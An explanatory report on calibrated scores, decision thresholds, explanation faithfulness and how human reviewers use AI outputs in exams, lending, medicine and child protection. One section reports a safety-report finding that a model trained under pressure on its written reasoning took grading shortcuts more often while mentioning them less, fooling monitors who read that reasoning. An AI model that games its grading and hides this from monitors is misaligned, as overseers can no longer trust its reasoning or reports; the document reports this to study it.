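The number of false flags hardly changes, because almost everyone is honest in both columns, but the number of correct flags falls by nine tenths. A supplier could truthfully advertise the same rates of 90 per cent and 1 per cent to both customers, but the second customer's reviewers would find that about 85 of every 100 people flagged had done nothing wrong.

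The same shift affects probabilities. Suppose the proctoring company calibrated its exam score on sessions of which 2 per cent involved help, and a college where the rate is 0.2 per cent now uses it. A score of 0.82 means odds of 0.82 to 0.18, or about 4.6 to 1. The odds of help before anyone sees the recording are about a tenth as high at the college, so the corrected odds are about 0.45 to 1, a probability of 0.31. This correction assumes that the model's input data follow the same patterns for honest candidates in both places, and likewise for dishonest candidates, so that only the proportions of the two groups differ.

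According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), a main reason to want calibrated scores is that an institution can use them to work out where to move the threshold when the base rate or the consequences of a mistake change. With only a rank or a similarity value, the institution has to find the new threshold by trial and error.

### Where the threshold comes from

Jeffrey's skater weighed the pleasure of skating against the danger of falling in. An institution can calculate its threshold the same way. Let *p* be the probability that a candidate had help, *C_FP* the loss from a false positive (cancelling an honest result) and *C_FN* the loss from a false negative (certifying a dishonest one). Suppose for now that correct decisions cause no loss.

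If the institution acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C_FP*. If it does not act, the expected cost is *p* × *C_FN*. Acting is cheaper when

(1 − *p*) × *C_FP* < *p* × *C_FN*

which rearranges to

*p* > *C_FP* / (*C_FP* + *C_FN*)

A testing organisation that thinks a wrongful cancellation is twice as bad as a missed cheat has a threshold of 2 / (2 + 1) = 0.67. A university considering expelling a student over the same recording thinks a wrongful expulsion is nine times as bad as a missed cheat, so its threshold is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.90. If both accept a score of 0.82, the testing organisation should cancel the result and the university should not expel the student, only because they weigh the harms differently.

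The formula works only if *p* is a real probability. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that a fixed threshold of this kind cannot guarantee the error rate the institution expects if the scores are overconfident or badly calibrated.

Correct decisions usually cost something as well, because even a patient who needs treatment has to go through it. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026) gives the fuller version, which subtracts the cost of the correct decision from the cost of the corresponding mistake:

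threshold = (*C_FP* − *C_TN*) / ((*C_FP* − *C_TN*) + (*C_FN* − *C_TP*))

*C_TN* is the cost of correctly leaving a case alone, and *C_TP* is the cost of correctly acting on one. The paper is about atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. As the assumed probability of a stroke rises from 2.5 to 5.5 per cent, the best threshold for treating a patient as having the condition falls from 0.38 to 0.22.

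People can disagree by much more than that about how bad each mistake is. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) considers whether to offer a donated kidney in the normal order or out of sequence, and tests seven views of how the two possible mistakes compare. The thresholds range from 0.10 to 0.91, so nearly any score could justify either action, depending on the view.

In the exam case from the first section, a score above 0.60 leads to a review rather than an immediate cancellation, so the threshold needs a different calculation. Brom and Weigang show that software should settle a case alone only when the expected cost of a mistake is lower than the cost of asking a person. If a missed cheat costs the testing organisation £500 and a review costs £20, the software should certify only sessions that score below 20 / 500 = 0.04. A threshold of 0.60 would make sense only if each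 review cost £300. An organisation that chose 0.60 because it had few reviewers would certify candidates who scored between 0.50 and 0.60, even though it estimated that they had more likely than not received help.

### Who has decided by then

The formula can also show what relative costs a threshold implies. CredWise predicts a default when the probability reaches 0.23, which is the right threshold for a lender who thinks a missed default is about 3.3 times as bad as wrongly flagging a good borrower. On the 2018 loans, it flagged 22,091 borrowers, of whom 16,342 had repaid, and it missed 3,118 defaults. At those relative costs, using the model would have cost about a tenth less than lending to everybody. A lender who thought the two mistakes equally bad would have done far better to lend to everybody, because that would have led to 8,867 mistakes, all of them defaults, compared with the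 model's 19,460.

CredWise also shows reviewers a risk level, which is low below 0.15, medium from 0.15 and high from 0.30. Tiwari presents these bands only as a way to organise the display, but they hide differences, as Kentucky's labels did. A borrower at 0.16 and one at 0.29 both appear as medium, although the second is almost twice as likely to default. The threshold of 0.23 falls within the medium band, so that label does not show which side of the threshold a borrower is on.

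Rewording the question put to a language model can change how many cases score above a threshold, just as moving the threshold would. In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, which cancer patients would die within 90 days of leaving hospital. They counted any score of 0.5 or more as a prediction of death. The model predicted that 69 per cent of the patients would die with one wording and 36 per cent with another, while 16 per cent actually died. Fitting a separate threshold for each type of cancer, with the second wording, raised accuracy from 75.1 to 86.5 per cent but did not improve how the model ranked the patients. Predicting that every patient would survive was 83.6 per cent accurate.

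Whoever sets the threshold, draws the bands or words the question has made part of the decision, usually months before the reviewer opens a file. If that person works for the score supplier, the institution using the score may not know that anyone made a choice. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) proposes keeping thresholds outside the model and recording which ones applied to each case. An institution could then change its policy without retraining the model, and an auditor could see who changed it and when. The record would not show whether the weights given to different errors in setting a threshold were reasonable, but it would give people a specific threshold to dispute.

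### How well language models' stated probabilities hold up

A bank can ask a language model for the probability that a borrower will default, and the model will write one. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that this figure is just more text, because a model learns how people talk when they feel sure but not how often they are right. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 partly support this view, but the results vary widely by model and task.

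*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88 per cent, but only 79 per cent of their answers were right. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be. In one test they estimated the age at which a person would die and the chance that the estimate was close. They gave a 34.2 per cent chance of being within a year, when the true chance was 9.6 per cent, and an 80.5 per cent chance of being within 20 years, when the true chance was 92.0 per cent. Models that reason at length before answering did better, but even their confidence figures were multiples of five 61 per cent of the time. If a model gives only 80 or 85 per cent, a threshold of 0.82 has the same effect as one of 0.84.

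Models differ widely in calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable. Guessing at random and stating 25 per cent confidence would give a Brier score of 0.188, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, while five models did worse than random guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was among Google's newest, so an institution cannot assume that an upgrade will improve calibration.

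*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026) reports an October 2026 test in which four models were asked for the probability that each of 675 late-stage cancer trials would run to completion. About 75 per cent did, and giving that rate for every trial would produce a Brier score of 0.185 (lower is better). Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.101 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.129. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered 0 or 100 for 85 per cent of the trials and scored 0.223, which Platt scaling reduced to 0.148.

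These results overstate the models' ability, as Fezzi shows. From a trial's design alone, the models could give its exact registry number for 43 to 69 per cent of the trials, so they may have remembered some of the outcomes. The records also listed how many patients had enrolled, which is a strong clue when a trial has stopped early. With enrolment hidden, Claude ranked a completed trial above a stopped one 90 per cent of the time in the main set, but 72 per cent of the time in 136 trials whose outcomes became final after 1 December 2025. A bank that tests a language model on old, well-documented cases could overestimate it in the same way.

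Some results are much better. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), language models predicted how often an AI agent would succeed at a set of cybersecurity tasks, and their ECE was between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points. The models had descriptions and results for all the other agents, which is more relevant evidence than a lender usually has about an applicant. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), the average of seven models' probabilities for football results roughly matched what happened. The models also gave each forecast a separate confidence rating. Their favoured result was right 49.8 per cent of the time in the least confident group and 73.1 per cent in the most confident, so the rating ranked the forecasts well, although it was not a probability.

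Language models commonly rank cases fairly well but give inaccurate probabilities. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) used models to predict facts about people and cases in 31 datasets. They took the probabilities from the models' internal output instead of asking the models to state them. The typical expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.24 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.17 for a small Llama model. The scores for a dataset were often all too high or all too low, while the ranking stayed fairly good. Platt scaling can correct this kind of error, but it needs past cases with known outcomes, and many institutions turn to a language model because they have none. Until an institution has checked a model on its own cases, it should use the model's stated probabilities only to rank cases.

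A model's internal activity may be a better guide to its accuracy than its stated confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that this activity carried a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer was right, and that the signal was almost unrelated to the stated confidence. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the signal cut the calibration error to between a quarter and a seventh of its original size. This requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models do not normally have.

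### Ranges and sets of answers

A supplier can also show how uncertain the score itself is. If a score of 0.82 has a likely range of 0.60 to 0.93, a little more evidence could move the case below the testing organisation's threshold of 0.67, whereas with a range of 0.78 to 0.86 it probably would not. The range is useful when the reviewer can still get more evidence, for example by cleaning up the audio or asking the candidate for an explanation. If she has to decide at once, the range should make no difference, because the expected loss from each choice depends only on the single best estimate of the probability.

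Another method, *conformal prediction*, returns a set of answers instead of a number. It uses past cases to make the sets just large enough to include the right answer in, say, 90 per cent of cases. In the exam case, the software would return "help", "no help" or both, and sessions with both would go to a person, so the software would not have to choose a single answer every time. But the 90 per cent is an average over all cases, and the sets may include the right answer less often in rare ones. If 2 per cent of sessions involve help, software that always returned "no help" would be right 98 per cent of the time but miss every session that involved help.

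*From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* proposes telling people the consequences of each choice rather than the model's confidence. The testing organisation counts the harm of a missed cheat as 1 and of a wrongful cancellation as 2. At a score of 0.82, cancelling therefore has an expected harm of 0.18 × 2 = 0.36, and certifying has an expected harm of 0.82. A reviewer who sees those two figures gets the organisation's view of the harm along with the model's estimate, and in practice the figures are a recommendation to cancel.

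## The rationale: what an explanation can and cannot show

A reviewer who sees a score of 0.82 and the expected harm of each choice still doesn't know what in the recording produced the score. She needs a rationale for that. Software can produce several kinds, and they answer different questions:

| Rationale | Example | Question it answers | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason codes | "Debts too high for income" | Which standard reasons counted most against this person? | Whether the facts behind each reason are right |
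| Feature attributions | "Second voice: +0.51" | How far did each input move the score from a typical one? | Whether the input is right and ought to count so much |
| Counterfactual | "With 300 more in monthly income the score would pass" | What small change would alter the outcome? | Whether the recorded figure is right |
| Pointer to evidence | Minute 47 of the video | Where should somebody look? | The evidence itself |
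| Free text | A paragraph by a language model | Whatever the prompt asked | Each factual statement, against the file |

### Reason codes and Shapley values

A lender produces reason codes by writing a list of standard phrases and linking each one to inputs of its model. When the lender refuses an applicant, software ranks the inputs by how much they counted against her and prints the phrases for the top few. American lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, and this duty remained in force after official guidance on it was withdrawn in May 2025, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

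The ranking can come from *feature attributions*, which divide a score among the model's inputs. *Shapley values* are a widely used kind. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to share out a group's winnings among its members. Suppose the exam model uses only two facts, that the candidate often looked away and that the microphone picked up a second voice:

| What the model has | Score |
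|---|---|
| Neither fact | 0.10 |
| Looking away only | 0.20 |
| Second voice only | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.82 |

The voice adds 0.40 if the model gets it first and 0.62 if the model already has the other fact. Its Shapley value is the average over the two possible orders:

second voice: ½ × (0.50 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.82 − 0.20) = 0.51

looking away: ½ × (0.20 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.82 − 0.50) = 0.21

The two values add up to 0.72, exactly the gap between 0.10 and 0.82. With more inputs, the calculation averages over every possible order. CredWise, the experimental loan system from the last section, has 18 inputs and therefore 262,144 possible combinations of known and unknown facts, so practical software needs faster methods.

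Most models cannot accept "unknown" as an input, so the software usually substitutes values from other cases, which somebody has to choose. If it compares the candidate only with people whose recordings also contain a second voice, the starting score is 0.50, and looking away accounts for all of the remaining 0.32 and the voice for none. Both sets of numbers are correct, but a reviewer who saw only one might get quite a different idea of why the model flagged the session.

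Attributions can also reassure people more than they should. Tiwari found that CredWise's inputs had almost the same order of importance in 2017 and 2018, with a correlation of 0.996 between the two rankings. The model evidently used its inputs in much the same way in both years, but a model that relied on the wrong inputs could be just as consistent.

### Counterfactuals

A *counterfactual* describes a slightly different case that would have had a different outcome. Huang and Grote (2026) explain in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that an algorithm often searches for the smallest change to the input that alters the output. The algorithm can do this without access to the inside of the model, as long as it can run the model many times.

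Suppose a bank has recorded an applicant's monthly income as 2,100, and the software reports that 2,400 would have been enough. A reviewer who opens the payslips and sees 2,450 has found an error that changes the result. But "similar" needs a definition, and Huang and Grote note that people dispute whether a sensible one exists. The definition determines whether an extra 300 in income is a smaller change than one fewer credit card, and therefore which counterfactual the reviewer sees and which document she is likely to open.

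If the applicant accepts the refusal, she can use the counterfactual for what researchers call *recourse*, which here means trying to earn 300 more and applying again. If she thinks the refusal was a mistake, she wants grounds to have it revoked, and telling her to earn more assumes that the bank was right. Huang and Grote conclude that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. If the bank's file contains a court judgment against somebody else with the same name, a counterfactual about income will not reveal it. Huang and Grote suggest letting people test a limited number of changes of their own, so that this applicant could ask for her score without the judgment.

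### Pointers and written reasons

A pointer to evidence is the easiest rationale to check, because the reviewer can, for example, play minute 47 of a recording herself. The evidence can help her decide even if it had no effect on the score. CredWise searches a lending policy for passages relevant to an application and shows them beside the prediction. The best search method ranked the right section first in 93 per cent of 28 test searches. But the default model doesn't use the policy, so the passages don't explain its prediction.

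An explanation that points to moments in a recording can leave out others that matter. If the software shows only moments that support the score, the reviewer may never play minute 46, where somebody turns on the radio. A supplier could reduce this problem by also showing the evidence that most favours the candidate.

A language model can write a free-text rationale in at least two ways. It can turn another model's attributions into sentences, which the institution can then compare with the numbers. Or it can produce both the score and the reasons itself, in which case nothing guarantees that the reasons are connected to the score. In both cases the reviewer can check whether the candidate looked away 31 times. She can do much less to check "behaviour consistent with outside assistance", which restates the score as if it were a finding.

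### Did the stated reasons move the score?

A rationale can describe the file correctly and still misrepresent the model's behaviour. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines *faithfulness* as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. If the exam model gave a high score because of the candidate's accent, a rationale that cites the second voice is not faithful, even though there was a second voice.

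The simplest way to test a rationale is to change an input and run the model again. A tester could mute only the second voice at minute 47. If the score drops sharply, the voice mattered, and the original rationale should have mentioned it. If the new rationale still cites a second voice, it does not reflect the input. The tester could then change something that should not matter, such as the candidate's name. If the score changes and the rationale does not mention the name, the rationale has omitted part of the cause. A rationale that did mention the name would be faithful, but it would also show that the model was unfit to use.

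An institution can run this test on a commercial language model because the test needs no access to the model's internals. The institution should repeat each run, since the same model may write different reasons for the same case. The test covers only the inputs someone thought to change, and the accent may not be among them. Removing an input can also create a case unlike anything in the training data, which Shanklin and colleagues say can distort evaluations.

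Researchers have turned the idea into formulas, which sometimes disagree. Two of them apply to a rationale that picks out certain facts as the reasons:

sufficiency = score − score with only the stated reasons (lower is better)

comprehensiveness = score − score without the stated reasons (higher is better)

Suppose a more complicated exam model also uses answer times and again gives a score of 0.82. One rationale cites only the voice, and another cites only the answer times:

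| Stated reason | Score with only this fact | Score without this fact |
|---|---|---|
| Second voice | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Answer times | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The voice does better on sufficiency (0.32 against 0.52) because the score stays closer to 0.82 when the model has only the voice. The answer times do better on comprehensiveness (0.27 against 0.12) because the score falls further without them. The two measures can rank facts differently when some of the facts overlap. A candidate who talks to somebody in the room probably also looks away, so without the voice the model can still get much of the same information from the gaze.

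A third formula, *infidelity*, tests attributions by comparing the change in score they predict with the actual change when the input is altered. It squares the difference and averages it over many alterations. In the two-fact example, the Shapley value predicts that removing the voice will lower the score by 0.51, but the score falls by 0.62, from 0.82 to 0.20. The Shapley value was calculated correctly. It differs from the actual change because it is an average over several situations, and the reviewer may want to know about only one of them.

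Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement, and that an explanation's purpose must determine which test to use. They examined a method an American bank had proposed for choosing the reasons in refusal letters, and found that the purpose of the letters justified some of the method's choices but left others open. An applicant who asks whether she would have got the loan without a particular debt needs something close to comprehensiveness, while an auditor who asks whether the stated reasons were enough to produce the refusal needs sufficiency. A supplier that advertises "faithful explanations" should therefore say which test they passed.

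### When the reasoning leaves out the shortcut

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not show how they reached the answer. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that models were mostly robust when researchers altered their written reasoning. This robustness is good for accuracy, but it leaves unclear how well the text explains the answer. The models may have corrected the altered steps, or those steps may never have mattered much to the answer.

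Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives a more direct warning. To estimate what happens when training acts on a model's written reasoning, Google analysed a small run in which training had put direct pressure on that reasoning. The model sometimes took shortcuts, which are ways of earning a good grade without doing the task properly. Over the run, words related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

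Anyone who monitored this model by reading its reasoning would have concluded that it was cheating much less, when it was cheating more. In a comparable run, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant after Google hid the reasoning. Google treats this as evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning led the model to mention shortcuts less.

The percentages do not carry over to rationales for scores, so they are not evidence that a third of credit rationales hide the real reasons. Google analysed one small run that was not part of any production model, and the model's objective was to get good grades on tasks, not to estimate whether a borrower would default. The result also does not apply to Shapley values, which come from a formula, not from training to please a reader.

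The mechanism could carry over, however. Suppose a lender trains a language model to score applicants and penalises every rationale that mentions a postcode. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer using postcodes or by no longer mentioning them, and reviewers would see no postcodes in the rationales either way. The same problem could arise if a supplier rewarded rationales that reviewers rated highly. It would be safer to remove the postcode from the input, check for other inputs that stand in for it, and leave the rationale out of the training reward. A tester could then change the address and see whether the score moved.

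### Why a good explanation can accompany a wrong decision

In the exam case, the second voice was real and may well have raised the score, but it came from a radio, so the cancellation was wrong. Several recent papers argue that common explanation methods generally have this problem.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish two ways a decision can be wrong. It can misjudge the truth, as when a school punishes a student who did not cheat. It can also misjudge what the recorded facts support, as when those facts justify a 0.40 probability of cheating but the model gives 0.82, which is above the school's threshold of 0.67. They then ask whether a person could establish either error by comparing an explanation with common sense.

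Freiesleben and colleagues give an example using LIME, a method that makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear formula to the results. Suppose LIME finds that asking for a larger loan would have raised an applicant's chance of approval. This conflicts with the common-sense rule that asking for more shouldn't help, and it may well mean that the model is wrong about some applicants like her. But the model's decision about her can still be right, perhaps because her debts justify a refusal whatever amount she requests. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for counterfactuals and for *anchors*, which are sets of conditions that nearly always produce the same output in similar cases. Even when the common-sense rule is correct, the conflict shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near the case. Most models have errors somewhere,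 so this is weak evidence about any one decision.

A rule that similar applicants should get similar answers may also be wrong, because two almost identical applicants can deserve different answers if one is 17 and the other is 18. The same is true of a rule that higher income should always improve an applicant's score. Higher income usually makes repayment more likely, but a very high income may come from irregular self-employment and so be less dependable.

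*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) sets a minimal standard by requiring only that an explanation reveal something about how the model decides that nobody could work out from its output alone. Without assumptions about the model, common methods fail to meet even this standard. Shapley-based explanations become informative for shallow decision trees, and counterfactuals for models whose output cannot change too abruptly. The methods therefore work best on fairly simple models, although institutions tend to want them for complicated ones.

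Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that would give better grounds for reversing a decision. One is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose a bank trains ten models in the same way, varying only choices such as the random starting point, and they perform about equally well. Seven would refuse an applicant and three would accept her. If refusal is what her details warrant, three models are wrong, and if not, seven are. So the chance that a model produced this way misjudges her is at least

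min(0.7, 0.3) = 0.3

This calculation assumes that the ten models are representative and her recorded details are correct. It also cannot detect a mistake that all the models share. A figure of 30 per cent would be a good reason to give her file to a reviewer with time to read it, but it would not prove that she deserves the loan.

Another kind of evidence is an incorrect input, such as the namesake's court judgment, if correcting it would change the outcome. The last kind is evidence the model never had. A student accused of using AI to write an essay might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts, and the exam candidate could point to her neighbour's radio. None of this comes from a standard explanation, although an explanation may help people find it. The candidate probably wouldn't have thought of the radio if nobody had told her about minute 47.

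Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge the burden on a bank, which would have to train several models, reveal more about its system and read whatever applicants sent in. They reply that if an institution cannot support people who want to contest a decision, perhaps it should not automate that decision. Their argument fits lending better than exam security, where a dishonest candidate could use repeated queries to learn how to avoid a flag. They leave such adversarial cases for future work.

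*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues for "justifiable" AI instead of explainable AI, with credit scoring as its example. The distinction is also useful for a reviewer at a bank. An explanation of the score can show her that a debt lowered it by 0.10, but to justify a refusal she has to show that refusing was right under the bank's rules, given everything in the file, which the model's arithmetic can't establish.

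### Finding errors, informing people and winning agreement

Institutions may want a rationale to help reviewers find errors, to satisfy the people affected, or to persuade everyone to accept the output. These aims often conflict. A reviewer looking for errors needs to know that the words at minute 47 are unclear and that the model often flags people in shared homes by mistake, although both facts make the score less persuasive. The candidate needs to know what the recording showed and what she could send in reply. A supplier trying to sell the system may prefer a confident paragraph that mentions none of this. The next section covers experiments on whether rationales make reviewers more accurate.

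The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* tells organisations to consider whether they are writing for staff, the people affected or auditors, because each group may need a different level of detail. It also separates explanations of the process, meaning how an organisation designed and governs its system, from explanations of the outcome in a particular case.

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release of November 2026, the results on seven-point scales were:

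| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached the recommendation) |

The researchers attribute the gain in trust to people's sense that the procedure was fair, and above all that the court had treated them with respect. This is a real benefit, and a litigant who understands a sound ruling may also avoid a hopeless and expensive appeal.

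However, fewer appeals are not a benefit in themselves. Suppose a court issues 1,000 unfavourable rulings, of which 100 are wrong, and half of the losing parties appeal. If explanations reduce that share to 40 per cent for correct and wrong rulings alike, the court receives 90 fewer appeals against correct rulings and 10 fewer against wrong ones. Ten more people are then left with a wrong ruling, and they trust the court more than before. A good explanation would reduce appeals against correct rulings and increase them against wrong ones. The reported results do not separate people with good grounds for appeal from people without them.

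A general description of how the AI worked lowered participants' intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as an explanation of the recommendation itself, which lowered it by 0.93 points. This suggests that participants were not mainly judging the merits of the ruling, since a general description would do little to help them judge whether the court had decided their own case correctly.

According to *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, letting people contest a ruling corrects errors and respects their dignity. Explanations that make people feel respected may support their dignity while weakening error correction. Real litigants may also behave differently from people imagining a case. The Nuffield Foundation's 2026 evidence review, *AI and justice*, found no study of how AI-assisted processes in UK justice settings affected the people whose cases went through them.

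A court that introduced explanations could test which effect they were having by giving them to some losing parties and not others. Independent judges could then re-examine a random sample of rulings from both groups, and the court could compare how often each group had appealed the rulings that the judges found wrong.

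## What reviewers do with scores and rationales

The adults who read an explanation of a court's ruling trusted the court more, but they had no case file to check the explanation against. Reviewers can check a score against the file and disagree with it. Researchers have repeatedly tested whether people in this position disagree at the right times, mostly in experiments but also in working courts and welfare offices. The results depend heavily on what people saw on the screen and what else they knew about the case.

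### How a score gets into a judgement

Suppose the exam reviewer sees the score of 0.82 before she plays the recording. She may start from that number and adjust too little for what she hears, which psychologists call *anchoring*. A researcher could detect it by giving other reviewers the same recording with a score of 0.30 and comparing their decisions.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence should outweigh it. The reviewer would show this bias if she recognised the second voice as a football commentator's but still cancelled the result because the score was high. Agreeing with the model does not by itself prove automation bias, since the model may well be right.

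An accurate model can also make a reviewer less attentive. If 98 of every 100 flags are right and she handles forty a week, she will see a wrong one less than once a week on average, and accepting flags without checking them will rarely get her into trouble. Crosman (2026) reported in *Another potential AI problem* that bank leaders have started to worry about this.

*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to discount a machine's advice more than the same advice from a person. A reviewer with this tendency would dismiss the 0.82 score but pay attention if a colleague told her the session looked suspicious.

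A reviewer may also override the score for some candidates and not for others, perhaps more readily for people like herself. The *override rate*, the share of cases in which a reviewer goes against the score, is a poor guide to how well she uses it. Suppose 10 of 100 flags are wrong and she overrides 10. If she overrides the 10 wrong ones, no mistakes remain. If she picks 10 at random, she will on average correct one mistake and reverse nine correct flags, leaving 18 mistakes, up from 10.

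### Better than people alone, worse than the better of the two

In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. An earlier analysis, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. Both analyses put very different tasks on one scale by dividing each difference by the spread of the results:

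*g* = (average for people with AI − average for the comparison) / standard deviation

If people alone average 70 marks with a standard deviation of 10, a *g* of 0.53 means that people with AI average about 75. The two analyses found:

| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever was better alone, people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

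The AI therefore helped people, but on average whichever was stronger, the person or the AI, would have done better still working alone. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output, as happens when an institution keeps decision authority with a reviewer.

The average combines very different results across tasks. In the 2024 analysis, people working with AI did better than either people or AI alone when the people were better than the AI (*g* = +0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, which used the same interface and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on each. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI. At identifying birds,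 they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task are better at judging when to distrust the AI.

The 2026 figures need some caution. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, and they measured speed and creative quality as well as accuracy. AI agents also did nearly all the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. Still, the newer analysis reaches the same conclusion from almost entirely different experiments, which makes it harder to blame the loss on older, weaker models.

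The relevant row of the table depends on whether the law requires a person to decide. If it does, the useful comparison is between that person working with the AI and working alone, and the AI usually helps. An institution that is free to let the model decide should also test the model alone, or it will not find out whether its reviewers are making the results worse.

### Counting the same evidence twice

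A radiology experiment shows in more detail how people can lose accuracy by looking at a good score. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess past chest X-rays. The radiologists had only the image for some cases, and for others they also had the patient's clinical history, an AI model's probabilities that certain conditions were present, or both. The AI supplied these scores but did not recommend treatment. Because many of the conditions have no definitive test, the researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five senior specialists.

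The model alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved the radiologists' own estimates about 18 per cent closer to the model's, but did not improve their accuracy on average. The probabilities helped when the model was confident that a condition was absent, but did harm when the model gave a middling probability and when the radiologist was already confident that nothing was wrong.

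Someone who combined evidence perfectly would not do worse on average with more of it. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists made two errors. They gave the model too little weight compared with their own view, which alone would only have reduced the benefit. They also treated the model's probability as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same image. This second error can make a radiologist do worse than if she had never seen the score.

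To see how, suppose a condition affects 10 per cent of patients. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 0.30. The model, working from the same shadow, also gives 0.30. In odds, the shadow has moved her from 1 to 9 (0.11) to 3 to 7 (0.43), so it multiplied the odds by about 3.9. If she treats the model's figure as fresh evidence, she multiplies by 3.9 again:

0.43 × 3.9 ≈ 1.65, a probability of 0.62

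If the model has picked up only the shadow, the right answer is still 0.30. An exam reviewer can make the same mistake. She hears a second voice, sees a high score and feels doubly sure, even though the voice caused the high score.

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should diagnose each case, based on accuracy and the cost of radiologists' time. The best choice was usually the radiologist alone or the model alone, and rarely the two together. Many more cases would have gone to both if radiologists had properly weighed the model's prediction against their own judgment, so training could change the result. The calculation leaves out accountability, which may be a reason to keep a radiologist on a case that the model would have diagnosed slightly better.

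### When the reviewer knows something the model does not

Clinical history, which the model did not have, brought the same radiologists about 4 per cent closer to the specialists' opinion. The gain is modest, but it supports the argument that reviewers are most useful when they have information the model lacks. A trial in child protection supports the argument more strongly.

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied a large Colorado county where teams of about five social workers decide, often within minutes, which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random selection of households, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that ranked each child's risk of entering foster care within two years. The team saw no explanation of the score and no recommendation. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children.

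Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower among children whose teams could see the score. A wider index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, but this result only just passed the usual statistical test (*p* = 0.046), so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The teams investigated no more families than before, but they investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of the healthier ones.

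They did not achieve this by following the score. Investigations did not increase for the children with the highest scores. The model relied mainly on a family's history with the agency and had no access to the new allegation, which the team heard in full before looking up the score. Notes from the meetings suggest that seeing the score led the team to focus more on what had recently changed in the family. The researchers think it saved workers some of the work of searching old records, and the gains were largest in the more complicated cases.

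The contrast with radiology is probably due to the evidence the reviewers had. Each radiologist was looking at the image that the model had already analysed, whereas the social workers had an allegation that could not have influenced the score. The social workers therefore had less evidence that they might count twice and more that they could add to the score.

Grimon and Mills could not legally let the algorithm decide alone, so they estimated how it would have performed. They concluded that the teams with the score would probably have outperformed it in both child safety and fairness. Teams with the score also investigated fewer low-scoring Black children without a detectable rise in harm, which is somewhat reassuring about race. But Black children made up less than 4 per cent of the sample, so this result needs repeating.

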